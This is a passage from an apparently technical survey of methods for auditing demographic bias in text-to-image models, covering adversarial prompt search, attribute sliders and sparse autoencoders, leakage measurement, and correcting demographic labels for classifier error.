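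4. The program keeps the best candidates, adds the next words and repeats until the prompts are complete.

The P(s) term keeps the prompts readable. An older search method without it produced strings such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody". The classifier needs the model's internal activations, so outsiders can't use this search on a closed product.

To test the prompts, the researchers removed any that revealed the gender, generated ten images from each of the rest, and labelled the images with a separate classifier. They tried the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias. The table gives the share of men for prompts meant to produce men and the share of women for prompts meant to produce women. The first row gives both shares for a single neutral set.

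| Source of the prompts | Original: men | Original: women | Retrained: men | Retrained: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, neutral instructions | 69% | 27% | 59% | 36% |
| Language model told to bias the images subtly | 85% | 46% | 73% | 41% |
| Bias-Guided Prompt Search (λ = 100) | 91% | 66% | 76% | 42% |

On a standard list of occupations, the retrained model's images showed men 49% of the time, so it would have passed a test of equal shares. The search revealed that this balance did not extend to other prompts. Small additions to a prompt could have a large effect. In the original model, adding "with intense focus" raised the share of men among scientists from 65% to 95%.

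Some of the prompts were less neutral than intended. One published example describes an engineer in a red dress with a pearl, and another mentions a doctor's commitment to "her patient's well-being". A model that draws a woman for either prompt is only following the text.

The search also lost its advantage on newer models. On Flux, a language model simply told to bias the images reached 81% men and 68% women, compared with 68% and 53% for the best searches. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed the same pattern. Plitsis and colleagues ran these searches with one noise sample instead of ten to save computing time, which may have weakened them. Still, an auditor of a recent model should try the plain instruction first, since it takes little computing time and needs only black-box access.

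*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that produce biased images, without needing access to the image model's internals. A language model writes a batch of prompts, the program keeps those with the most biased images, and the language model alters them to make the next batch. To score a prompt, the program compares its images with descriptions that the language model generates as plausible readings of the prompt. For example, "a nurse" scores as more biased if none of its images resembles "an elderly male nurse". On a set of occupations, the bias ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the gender imbalance in US employment data. The method can find biases that nobody thought to look for, such as Flux's tendency to show nurses in masks, but it measures bias only against the descriptions the language model generates.

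Any such search is meant to find the worst cases. If a prompt yields 91% men, the auditor knows that the model can be that skewed, but not how often ordinary users will see such a result.

### Changing the hidden instructions

An auditor with enough access can keep the user's prompt the same and change the system prompt, the standing instruction that many models add to it. Park and colleagues found that removing this instruction made the embeddings of job titles less gendered but had a much smaller effect on the finished images.

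The bias score runs from 0, when all groups appear equally often, to 1, and averages the scores for gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. Without the system prompt, it fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5. SANA's score for gender alone rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.916. Most of the skew in these two models must therefore have a source other than the default system prompt.

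Writing a better system prompt helped more than deleting the old one. The researchers' method, FairPro, writes a new system prompt for each request after having the language model consider which stereotypes the request might trigger. It lowered the overall score to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and 0.790 for SANA, but both models remained far from equal shares. A fixed instruction to be fair did not work. On plain job titles, it raised Qwen-Image's score from 0.859 to 0.880 and SANA's from 0.857 to 0.872.

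### When the added word changes something else

The main weakness of prompt comparisons is that naming an attribute is itself unusual. People tend to mention an attribute when it is unexpected, as Seshadri and colleagues found in captions of female mechanics. A model trained on such captions may therefore produce different images partly because the prompt mentions the attribute, and not only because of the attribute itself.

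In SODA's tests, GPT Image-1 printed "Latinx Time" on clocks, and Qwen-Image put the faces of elderly people on cups. When asked for a "cup for women", Imagen 4 and Flux 2 Pro drew menstrual cups. This probably explains why Imagen's cups for women were mostly plastic and had no handle. SODA scored these differences as a change in design, although the model had drawn a different object.

In images of people, naming one trait in the prompt can shift others. Park and colleagues compared plain job titles with ones that also named a trait, and left that trait out of the score. In Qwen-Image, the score for ethnicity rose from 0.725 to 0.828, while the score for age fell from 0.823 to 0.786. Chinchure and colleagues found that naming a continent changed the proportion of men among pharmacists. Because correcting one bias can worsen another, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues built a tool to measure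 such links in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*.

One way auditors can check for these problems is to reword the prompt. When Choi and colleagues replaced "for women" with "designed for women", and did the same for the other groups, the average CDS fell by 10.6%. With "targeted at", it fell by only 0.4%. The differences between groups therefore didn't depend on the word "for". But every version still named a group, so this check can't isolate the effect of naming a group.

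Comparing two named groups better isolates the attribute's effect. The prompts "male engineer" and "female engineer" both add a word about gender, so the effect of mentioning gender at all partly cancels out. SODA's CDS has this advantage over its BDS, which compares a named group with none. The effect cancels less fully if one phrase is much rarer than the other in the training captions. The auditor could also add an irrelevant word, such as "left-handed", to see how much the images change when the prompt merely gets longer.

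Someone should look at the images before trusting the scores. Choi and colleagues found the menstrual cups by inspecting all 8,000 images by hand.

How much the weakness matters depends on what the auditor wants to measure. When a user types "laptop for women", the whole phrase affects the images, so an audit of what users will see should measure its full effect. An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of gender must change gender without adding a word, which usually means working with the model's weights or internal states.

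## Changing one attribute at a time inside the model

With white-box access, an auditor can keep the prompt "a photo of an engineer" and the seed fixed, and alter numbers inside the model so that the engineer looks older. The auditor can make this change in smaller steps than words such as "middle-aged" and "elderly" allow, and watch what else changes in the picture.

Researchers built most of these methods to give artists finer control or to reduce bias. Some act on the text embedding, some on the model's weights, and some on its activations, which are the numbers the network computes while generating an image.

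### How a Concept Slider works

The method that most later work builds on or compares itself with comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*. It needs a target concept c, such as "person", and two opposed descriptions, such as c₊ = "old person" and c₋ = "young person". The aim is a modified model P* that still draws people but favours pictures that fit c₊ over pictures that fit c₋:

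P\*(X | c) ∝ P(X | c) · [P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X)]^η

Here X is a picture, P is the original model and η sets how strongly the descriptions count.

An image model doesn't calculate P(c₊ | X), the probability that a description fits a picture. But Bayes' rule turns it into P(X | c₊)·P(c₊) / P(X), and P(X) cancels because it appears in both halves of the fraction. The next step is to take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to X, which is the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the probability fastest. P(c₊) and P(c₋) don't depend on the picture, so they drop out:

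∇log P\*(X | c) = ∇log P(X | c) + η[∇log P(X | c₊) − ∇log P(X | c₋)]

A diffusion model already estimates these gradients. According to a statistical result called Tweedie's formula, each gradient is the noise that the network predicts, multiplied by a negative number that depends only on the noise level. That number is the same in every term, so the equation also holds for the predictions themselves:

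ε\*(x, c, t) = ε(x, c, t) + η[ε(x, c₊, t) − ε(x, c₋, t)]

where x is the unfinished picture at step t and ε is the predicted noise. The bracket is the difference between the network's predictions for an old person and for a young one.

Training teaches the model to make this shifted prediction when it receives only the target prompt. *FreeSliders* (2025), a later paper on sliders that need no training, describes the loss as the mean squared error between two predictions. One comes from the model with a LoRA adapter attached, given the target prompt. The other is the right-hand side of the equation, computed with the original model.

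To generate a picture, the computer adds the adapter, BA, to the original weights W at an adjustable strength:

W + αBA

where α is the scale factor. At α = 0 the model is unchanged. Raising α makes the person older, and a negative α makes the person younger, with no further training. The prompt can be "doctor" or "barista", although the slider learned from "person".

A single pair of descriptions often changes more than intended. If the model's old people are more often men than its young people, the bracket contains some gender as well as age. Gandikota and colleagues therefore repeat the pair for each term p in a list of attributes to preserve:

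ε\*(x, c, t) = ε(x, c, t) + η Σₚ [ε(x, (c₊, p), t) − ε(x, (c₋, p), t)]

When the list includes "woman" and "man", the training compares old women with young women and old men with young men. Gender is then the same on both sides of each subtraction, so most of its effect cancels out.

Gandikota and colleagues tested the age slider on 2,500 images from Stable Diffusion XL and found that it changed the person's apparent race or gender in 10% of them. Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that adds the word "old" to the prompt and is designed to keep the picture's structure, did so in 33%. The slider also moved the images further towards the requested age, so a weaker edit does not explain its smaller side effects.

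### Controls developed since

One approach changes the text embedding instead of the weights. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) finds a direction for an attribute by contrasting prompts, then adds a chosen amount of it to the embedding of a single word. In a picture of a doctor with a patient, this could make the doctor older without changing the patient. An auditor could use it to study scenes with several people, where an adapter that acts on the whole picture may change the others too.

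Both methods need someone to choose the attribute. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead discovers sliders from a single prompt. It generates about 5,000 images with different seeds, converts them into CLIP embeddings and finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. It then trains an adapter for each direction to move images along it. The method found 64 directions in under two hours on one high-end processor. A language model then named the sliders from pairs of images.

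The researchers measured variety and usefulness, not bias. In 72.4% of comparisons, people judged the slider images more diverse than those from the fast version of Stable Diffusion XL on which the sliders ran. The method is limited as an audit tool because it finds only attributes that already vary in the model's images. If a model generates a man for every engineer, the method won't find a gender slider.

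Sparse autoencoders work at a finer level. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor control. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations h as a much longer list of features s, with only a few active at once:

s = TopK(W_enc(h − b)), h ≈ W_dec·s + b

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training chooses the matrices so that the second equation recovers h as closely as possible. Ideally, each feature then represents one visible thing, such as short hair.

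Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on a face generator and on Stable Diffusion. To find the features that matter for gender, they trained a small classifier on the activations and calculated how much each feature contributed to its answer. They then multiplied the chosen features by a constant β and added only the resulting change back to the activations:

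h′ = h + W_dec(s′ − s)

On four occupations, with 500 images each, this reduced the distance from an even gender split from 0.564 to 0.046. The distance for age fell from 0.752 to 0.049, but the distance for race fell only from 0.558 to 0.401. The autoencoder also helped preserve the rest of the picture. In the face generator, changing the sparse features left images more similar to the originals than changing the raw units did (0.948 against 0.860, where 1 means identical CLIP embeddings).

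*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on Stable Diffusion's text encoder and changes the autoencoder's features before the generating network starts. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses one autoencoder to control many attributes, whereas Concept Sliders needs a separate adapter for each. It reports better results than Concept Sliders when several attributes are changed at once.

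Newer models such as FLUX.1 process text and picture together in a stack of transformer layers, so controls designed for older networks don't carry over directly. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a control for these newer models. It learns a vector for each attribute and adds it to the picture's activations at a few layers during roughly the first third of generation. In a test on 100 occupations with six seeds each, the gender balance score for FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.084 to 0.600, where 1 is an even split and 0 means only one gender appears. That corresponds to the less common gender making up 30% of the images instead of 4%. The images fitted their prompts almost as well as before.

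### Measuring entanglement

To use such a control in an audit, the auditor fixes a set of neutral prompts and seeds and generates the images with the control at zero. The auditor then raises the control in steps, generating the same set each time, and labels every image for all the attributes on a list, not just the one under control. If attribute A moves from A₀ to A₁ and another attribute B moves from B₀ to B₁, the leakage from A into B is

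leakage = (B₁ − B₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

The following figures are invented to show the calculation. An age control acts on pictures of engineers.

| Setting of the age control | Labelled old | Labelled man | Wearing glasses | Smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 15% | 60% |
| 1 | 35% | 54% | 21% | 58% |
| 2 | 52% | 60% | 29% | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Change from 0 to 3 | +0.50 | +0.15 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
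| Leakage | | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The share of images labelled "old" rises from 20% to 70% and the share labelled "man" rises from 50% to 65%, so the leakage into gender is 0.15/0.50 = 0.3. The set gains three images of men for every ten extra images of old people.

Some leakage may be acceptable. Older people are more likely to wear glasses, so the auditor might accept the 0.4. The 0.3 for gender is harder to defend, because women outlive men in most countries and a population of older people would therefore contain more women, not fewer. The auditor has to declare a target for each attribute here too.

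The ratio also shows only the net change. If 25% of the images switch from a woman to a man and 10% switch the other way, the share of men rises by 15 points, although gender has changed in 35% of the images. The auditor should therefore also report the share of images that switch, as Gandikota and colleagues did. The ratio can also miss a bias that is already near its maximum. If a model already draws 98% of engineers as men, ageing them can add at most 2 points, so the leakage will be close to zero however strongly the model links age with men.

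In *CompSlider*, Zhu, Duarte and colleagues (2025) measured entanglement by counting the images in which moving one slider also changed another attribute's score. They generated 7,500 images from 300 prompts, with sliders for age, anger, smiling, surprise and sadness at five settings each, and scored the attributes with a separate face classifier.

| Control | Entangled images | Range of the intended attribute |
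|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 28.99% | 49.46% |
| Concept Sliders | 27.22% | 54.43% |
| Prompt Sliders | 24.31% | 46.25% |
| CompSlider | 14.04% | 59.02% |

The last column is the difference in the classifier's score between a slider's lowest and highest settings. Prompt Sliders, which stores each control as a learned embedding, looks less entangled than Concept Sliders, but it also changed the intended attribute less. Dividing the first column by the second gives a rough version of the leakage ratio and reverses the order (0.53 for Prompt Sliders, 0.50 for Concept Sliders). Some entanglement in this test is unavoidable, because a face that smiles more will usually look less sad. The controls ran on different base models, so the table can't separate the entanglement caused by each control from that caused by its model.

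Auditors should look at the steps between the end points too. *SliderEdit++* (2026), a paper on sliders for editing images, scores how steadily an edit grows and how evenly it is spread:

U = exp(−std(d₁, …, d_T₋₁))

where each d is the distance between neighbouring images in a series of T. Equal steps give a score of 1. The paper found that existing sliders often jump abruptly. A jump could mean that the model has switched to a different person, in which case the change in gender says little about ageing.

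The strength settings of different controls have no common unit. *CASL* (2026) ran Concept Sliders at strengths from 1 to 128 to compare them with its own method. An auditor comparing two controls should match them by how far each moves the labelled age, not by α.

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) offers a useful example of how to record side effects. Two vision-language models score each edited portrait from 1 to 5 for the success of the edit and for changes in skin tone, race, gender and age. On the skin tone scale, 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin. The researchers treat a change in age as success if the instruction asks for an older face, and as an unintended effect otherwise. They checked the main group patterns against human judgments.

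An auditor must keep the images with side effects when calculating leakage, because they are the evidence of it. *VIBE* (2026) reasonably discarded such images because it used sliders to produce training examples for an image editor, not to audit a model. It rejected pairs in which the estimated gender changed, or in which a slider for something other than age changed the estimated age by more than three years.

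A control can also fail in the cases an auditor most needs to test. *Bias at the End of the Score* used a search for starting noise that produces a chosen race and gender. The search was most likely to fail for combinations of group and occupation that the model rarely draws, so an audit based only on successful searches would leave out the groups the model depicts least.

### Does the leak belong to the model or to the control?

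A developer shown a leakage of 0.3 could reply that the auditor built a bad age control, one that adds some masculinity along with the wrinkles. There is good evidence for this objection. Gandikota and colleagues' age slider changed race or gender in 10% of images when trained with terms that preserve other attributes, and in 36% when trained without them, on the same image model. Zhu and colleagues also reduced entanglement by changing how they trained their control. They blame entanglement on skewed combinations in the training images, such as young people smiling more than old people. Training the control on random combinations as well, and adding a term that keeps the person's identity stable, cut the entangled share from 36.68% to 14.04%.

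The simple slider's link between age and gender or race comes from the model itself. The slider was trained on the difference between the model's own predictions for an old person and a young person. If that difference includes gender, the model associates age with gender, at least when the prompt contains those words. The corrected slider tests whether the model can age a person without changing their gender. Low leakage there shows that the attributes are separable inside the model, but not that the model keeps them separate for ordinary users.

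An auditor can narrow down the source of the leakage by rebuilding the control from balanced pairs, with equal numbers of old and young women and of old and young men. If the leakage in the illustration falls from 0.3 to 0.05, most of it came from the way the original descriptions mixed age with gender. If it stays near 0.3, unbalanced training pairs don't explain it. The pairs can also be images instead of prompts. Gandikota and colleagues trained a slider for eye size on before-and-after pictures, which avoids words but requires pictures that differ only in eye size.

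The auditor also checks whether any disturbance of the network would produce more men. The auditor adds random changes at the same place, scaled so that the pictures change as much overall as they do under the age control. If 100 random directions rarely move the share of men by more than 4 points, disturbance alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 15 points. If they often move it by 15, the leakage figure is only weak evidence that the age control itself changes gender.

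Chen and colleagues ran a related check that varied the layers they steered but not the direction, so it can't replace the random-direction test. On Stable Diffusion 3, steering at their chosen layers raised the gender balance score from 0.113 to 0.597, and steering at randomly chosen layers raised it to 0.430. They read the gap as support for their choice of layers, but random layers gave about two thirds of the improvement. They also tried a simpler vector, the difference between the activations for two prompts, and the score stayed at 0.090. An auditor should first confirm that a control changes its own attribute, because a control that has no effect won't change other attributes either.

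The remaining check compares the control with counterfactual prompts. Suppose "a photo of an elderly engineer" raises the share labelled old from 20% to 90% and the share labelled man from 50% to 71%. The leakage is 0.21/0.70 = 0.3, the same as with the slider, and users will encounter it even if nobody builds a slider. However, if the slider was trained on prompts, it learned from similar words, so the two results are not fully independent. Agreement is more convincing if the control came from image pairs or a sparse autoencoder. If the prompt shows leakage and the balanced control doesn't, the wording is the more likely cause.

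Some leakage may reflect features that two attributes share. Among the features their method selected, Shi and colleagues found one for a sideways pose that was associated with both age and gender, because the pose often appears in images of older men. They identified it by looking at examples, not by measurement, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, it shows how a control for age could also affect gender even if its training pairs were balanced.

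### Tracing a skew to its source

White-box access can also help a developer decide which part of the model to repair. The text encoder is one suspect. Kuchlous et al. proved that a biased embedding is enough to skew the images under certain conditions. Let e(b) be the embedding of a plain prompt such as "nurse" and e(a₁+b) the embedding of "woman nurse". If

‖e(b) − e(a₁+b)‖ ≤ ε / (L√T)

then the total variation distance between the images for the two prompts is at most ε, and the distance between images for "nurse" and for "man nurse" is at least 1 − 2ε. T is the length of the denoising process, and L limits how fast the network's prediction can change when the embedding changes.

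The proof starts by showing that the predictions differ at each moment by at most L times the distance between the embeddings, or ε/√T. Squaring this and adding it up over the length T gives ε², which limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of difference between the two sets of images. Pinsker's inequality then keeps the total variation distance below ε. The proof also assumes that images of female and male nurses hardly overlap, so images for "nurse" that are close to one group must be far from the other.

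Kuchlous et al. acknowledge that the theorem's closeness requirement is extremely strict, so the theorem explains a mechanism without showing that real models meet its conditions. Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a small model from scratch on balanced images of nurses, philosophers and people in general, but gave it embeddings in which "nurse" was closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". Despite the balanced training images, the model drew mostly female nurses and male philosophers, and a roughly even mix for "person".

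The generating network can add to the bias in the text embeddings. *Generated Bias* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2024) compared gender associations in text embeddings with those in the finished images for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, using 28 subjects, from engineers to people using a hair dryer, with 20 images each. The gap between text and image scores averaged 0.05 for subjects traditionally associated with women and 0.01 for those associated with men. The paper also reports amplification of up to 26 times, but this is a ratio that becomes very large when the text score is close to zero. The highest ratio was for gymnastics, where the gap was an ordinary 0.05. Both models are now old, and text and image scores may not be on the same scale.

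Chen and colleagues tested individual layers of newer models. They ran two prompts that differed only in gender or race with the same seed, copied the image activations at one layer from one run into the other, and measured how similar the two final images became. In FLUX.1-dev, four layers scored notably higher than the rest. But the measure compares whole images, so a layer that sets the layout can score high while having little to do with gender. Steering also worked at random layers, which is another reason not to conclude that the bias is located in those four.

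In a more reliable result from the same work, Chen and colleagues steered only the image activations, and the model's internal representation of the text changed too. In these models, the text and image representations influence each other during generation, so an auditor who checks only the text encoder could miss part of the skew.

The step at which a control starts can also affect the audit. In experiments with coloured digits, Roos and colleagues found that the bias appeared early in generation. By the last steps the digit and its colour were in place, and only details remained. Gandikota and colleagues leave the slider's adapter off for the first steps to preserve the layout, so the original model may have settled the person's gender before the adapter switches on. This would make leakage look small. An auditor should record when the control starts and repeat the test with earlier starts.

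### Use in real audits

No published pre-release audit appears to have used sliders, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders to measure bias, though developers may run such audits privately. Smith and colleagues list human review, automated labelling, embedding analysis and standard benchmarks among the ways researchers audit image models, but they mention Concept Sliders only as a way to reduce bias. The papers on internal controls test how well a control works or how far it balances the output, usually on models that are already public.

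A developer who uses a control to fix a skew still needs to test the result with many different prompts, since the retrained model that Plitsis and colleagues examined was balanced on standard job titles but not on other prompts. There are no published leakage figures for current commercial models, so an auditor who measured leakage of 0.3 would have nothing to compare it with.

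## Labelling the people in generated images and correcting for labelling errors

Before an auditor can report that 30% of the engineers a model generates are women, a person or a program has to record the apparent gender in each of the 400 pictures. The effects and leakage figures in the last two sections also depend on such labels. Labelling errors can be large enough to turn a pass into a fail.

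### Ways of labelling an image

Auditors usually judge other labelling methods by how well they agree with human annotators. But human annotators are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree with each other. When two members of Mucher and colleagues' team labelled the apparent race of the people in 300 generated portraits, their agreement was 0.786 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

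A face classifier is a network that sorts faces into fixed categories. Common choices are DeepFace and FairFace. FairFace is also the name of the collection of labelled photographs used to train that classifier. The classifier finds a face, crops the picture around it and returns a gender, a race and an age. It is fast, but it can only use the categories it learned, mostly from photographs.

CLIP lets the auditor choose the categories by writing a description for each label, such as "A photo of a female" and "A photo of a male". The picture gets the label whose description has the embedding closest to its own. CLIP has its own biases, so a hard hat might make it more likely to label a picture "male", whoever is wearing the hat.

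Many recent audits instead use a general vision-language model to answer questions about the images, as Mucher and colleagues did with Gemini. Such a model can also label clothes, age or the design of a toaster.

### How BiasIG labels its images

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, describe a benchmark of 47,040 prompts with eight images generated for each, or more than 376,000 images per model. That was too many to label by hand, so they looked for a model to do it. They had ten trained annotators of varied ethnic backgrounds label the main person in 1,000 generated images covering all the groups in the benchmark, then compared the labels from several candidate models with the annotators' labels.

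| Labelling model | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100.0% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| InternVL | 100.0% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL after further training | 100.0% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

The benchmark has three age groups (up to 30, 31 to 60, and older), so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. CLIP and MiniCPM-V-2 did little or no better than that. Luo and colleagues chose InternVL, a small vision-language model, and trained it further on 195,028 FairFace photographs.

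The finished pipeline works like this:

1. The model answers questions about the person's sex, race and age, one after another.
2. If it answers "unknown" or finds no valid person, the program clears the conversation and tries again.
3. If it keeps failing, the program discards the image.
4. The program adds up the remaining labels for each prompt, and the benchmark's bias scores compare the totals with a target.

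Luo and colleagues rejected ordinary face classifiers because they can confuse the main person with a crowd in the background. This problem matters much more for street scenes than for single portraits.

The final accuracy of 98.6% is high, but it is an average and could hide a higher error rate for one group. It means 14 wrong labels in 1,000. If the four racial groups were equally large and all 14 errors fell in one of them, that group's error rate would be 5.6%. The paper also says that the model surpasses human consensus on ambiguous images, which is hard to interpret because human labels were the standard.

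### Which people get the wrong label

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, tested how accurately three tools label race and gender without using human annotators. They collected 1,832 faces from two recent models, using prompts such as "a group of three Black women", and treated the race and gender in the prompt as the correct labels for everyone in the picture. FairFace was 95.7% accurate on race and 99.7% on gender, and CLIP scored almost the same. DeepFace was 87.7% accurate on race and 92.7% on gender.

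CLIP did far better here than in the BiasIG test, where it reached 71.4% on race. The two tests used different images, and naming a race in the prompt may produce faces that are unusually easy to classify. Neutral prompts are likely to produce more ambiguous faces. Auditors therefore can't assume that a classifier will be as accurate on their images as it was in another audit.

Labelling errors are also more common for some groups than others. Before using FairFace to audit eight models in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested it on photographs. It was much less reliable for Latino and Indian faces than for White, Black and Asian ones, so they merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern people into a single group called "Others". Nineteen human raters had the same trouble, identifying White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy but often confusing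 the other three groups with one another.

In the portraits that Mucher and colleagues checked, agreement among Gemini and the two humans was only 0.463 for the Hispanic category. Gemini often labelled people as Hispanic when the humans saw them as White. Luo and colleagues omit the category, arguing that Hispanic people vary so much in appearance that a labeller would have to rely on stereotypes. Merging or dropping groups makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the audit can no longer detect a model that never draws Latino people.

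General vision-language models make similar mistakes. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several on FairFace photographs, and two labelled 73–84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. Another model's accuracy on East Asian faces rose by 24.3 points when the crop included more of the surroundings, which suggests that it relied partly on the background. In an audit, such a labeller could recognise Asian people in stereotypical settings but miss them in ordinary offices.

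Image style is another source of error, because the tools were trained on photographs. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) checked DeepFace on generated images by comparing its gender labels with one reviewer's for 50 of 8,100 images. The labels matched for 48. Because the sample is so small, the real rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. That is good enough to support the paper's main finding, that 76.4% of the people looked male, but not a result close to a pass mark.

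### Measuring skin tone

Auditors can avoid racial categories by measuring skin tone. The six-type Fitzpatrick scale was designed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and it separates light tones more finely than dark ones. The newer Monk scale has ten shades, but Mucher and colleagues found some of them hard to tell apart when they sampled colours from images.

They therefore measured colour directly. A network picks out the skin pixels, and a program averages their colour and converts it to CIELAB, a colour system with three coordinates. L\* measures lightness from 0 to 100, a\* runs from green to red, and b\* runs from blue to yellow. The hue is the angle arctan(b\*/a\*).

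Among people whom Gemini labelled as Black, the average L\* was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. Counting people by race would not reveal this difference.

However, pixel values also depend on the lighting. The same face measures darker in shadow than under a studio lamp, so a model that lit one group more brightly would seem to lighten that group's skin. Mucher and colleagues limited the problem by requesting ID-style portraits with a clean background, but their results may therefore not hold for the pictures that users normally request.

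### Correcting the count

For a label with two values, an auditor who knows the labeller's error rates can correct the total. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) applied this correction to image generators in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

Let sensitivity be the share of women whom the labeller labels as women, and specificity the share of men whom it labels as men. The women in the total are then the correctly labelled women plus the mislabelled men:

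observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

observed share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example of the 400 engineers, the labeller found 120 women, or 30%. Suppose that its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity 92%. The true share is then (0.30 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.22/0.87, or 25.3%. In whole images:

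| | Labelled as women | Labelled as men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 96 | 5 | 101 |
| Men | 24 | 275 | 299 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

The correction changes one of the earlier verdicts. Women make up 19.3% of US architecture and engineering workers, and the limit is a 10-point difference from that benchmark. The uncorrected share of 30% was 10.7 points above the benchmark, so the model failed. The corrected share of 25.3% is 6 points above it, so the model passes. Measured against equal shares, the shortfall grows from 20 points to 24.7.

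The raw count was too high because the set contains about three men for every woman, so there are more men than women to mislabel. With these error rates, even a model that drew only men would appear to draw 8% women, so labelling errors can make an extreme skew look milder. If the error rates are the same in two sets of images, they also shrink the observed difference between the sets to 0.87 of the real one. But adding "elderly" to a prompt may change how easily the labeller recognises women, in which case each set needs its own correction.

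Teo and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, an older face generator. Crowd workers had labelled the faces by hand, and 64.2% were women. Labelling them with a classifier that had an average accuracy of 97% gave 61.0%, and the correction raised this to 63.8%. Teo and colleagues also used CLIP to label images that Stable Diffusion generated from four neutral prompts. The uncorrected shares were off by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points, and the corrected ones by less than half a point. These errors are small, but some earlier papers had claimed fairness improvements that were even smaller.

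If the labeller had reported only 5% women, the formula would give a negative share, a sign of random variation or an incorrect specificity. The correction also widens the margin of error, here by about 15%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. With more than two groups, the auditor needs to know how often the labeller mistakes each group for every other and must solve a set of equations. When the labeller can barely tell two groups apart, small changes in the data produce large changes in the corrected shares.

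### Error rates from photographs

Many labelling tools come with error rates measured on photographs. Teo and colleagues found that these rates also worked well for correcting results from generated images in their tests. Their classifier correctly labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men in photographs, compared with 94.0% and 98.4% in StyleGAN2's images. Using the rates from StyleGAN2's images instead changed the corrected share only from 63.8% to 63.9%.

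The conditions in those tests favoured the classifier, though. StyleGAN2 and the classifier were trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits. For Stable Diffusion, the prompts asked for a face, and the researchers turned every picture grey before labelling it. An engineer in a helmet at the far end of a workshop is harder to classify than a face in a portrait.

The error rate can also be lower for generated images than for photographs. In tests by Wei and colleagues, FairFace was 97% accurate on gender in photographs and almost perfect on generated faces, although the prompts for those faces specified the gender.

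In the engineer example, suppose the 92% specificity was measured on photographs, and the labeller correctly labels 98% of the men in generated images. The corrected share is then 30.1%, and the model again fails against the workforce figure. If the real specificity is 88%, the share is 21.7%. An auditor whose result is near the pass mark should therefore have people label a sample of the audit's own images and estimate the error rates from it. The sample needs enough pictures of the rarer group, because a random 100 engineers might include only 25 women.

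### Invented people have no gender

The "true share" in the formula needs careful interpretation, because an engineer in a generated image has no gender or ethnicity, only an appearance that viewers interpret. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues make this objection to standard audits in *Stable Bias* (2023). They add that even a real person's appearance does not establish that person's gender or ethnicity, and that fixed categories can do harm when datasets and models pass them on.

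If they are right, sensitivity and specificity measure agreement with particular human viewers, and the 25.3% is the share of pictures in which those viewers would see a woman. Viewers from another country might assign the same faces to different ethnic groups.

I would be a mistake to conclude that the count is meaningless.

Auditors worry about harm that comes from what viewers see, and a viewer shown only male-looking engineers gets the same impression whether or not the figures have a gender. But the auditor should describe the result accurately, as Wei and colleagues do when they write of "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces.

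### Comparing clusters instead of assigning labels

Luccioni and colleagues propose a way to measure variety without labelling the people in the images. They combined 17 ethnicity phrases with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person" to make 68 prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". DALL-E 2 and two early versions of Stable Diffusion generated 2,040 images from these prompts. A vision-language model turned each image into an embedding, and an algorithm sorted the embeddings into 24 clusters of similar images.

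The researchers then generated portraits for 146 occupations and assigned each portrait to a cluster. A system shows little variety if most of its portraits fall into a few clusters. One cluster, which came mainly from prompts for White men or for people of unspecified gender, contained 40.1% of the occupation portraits.

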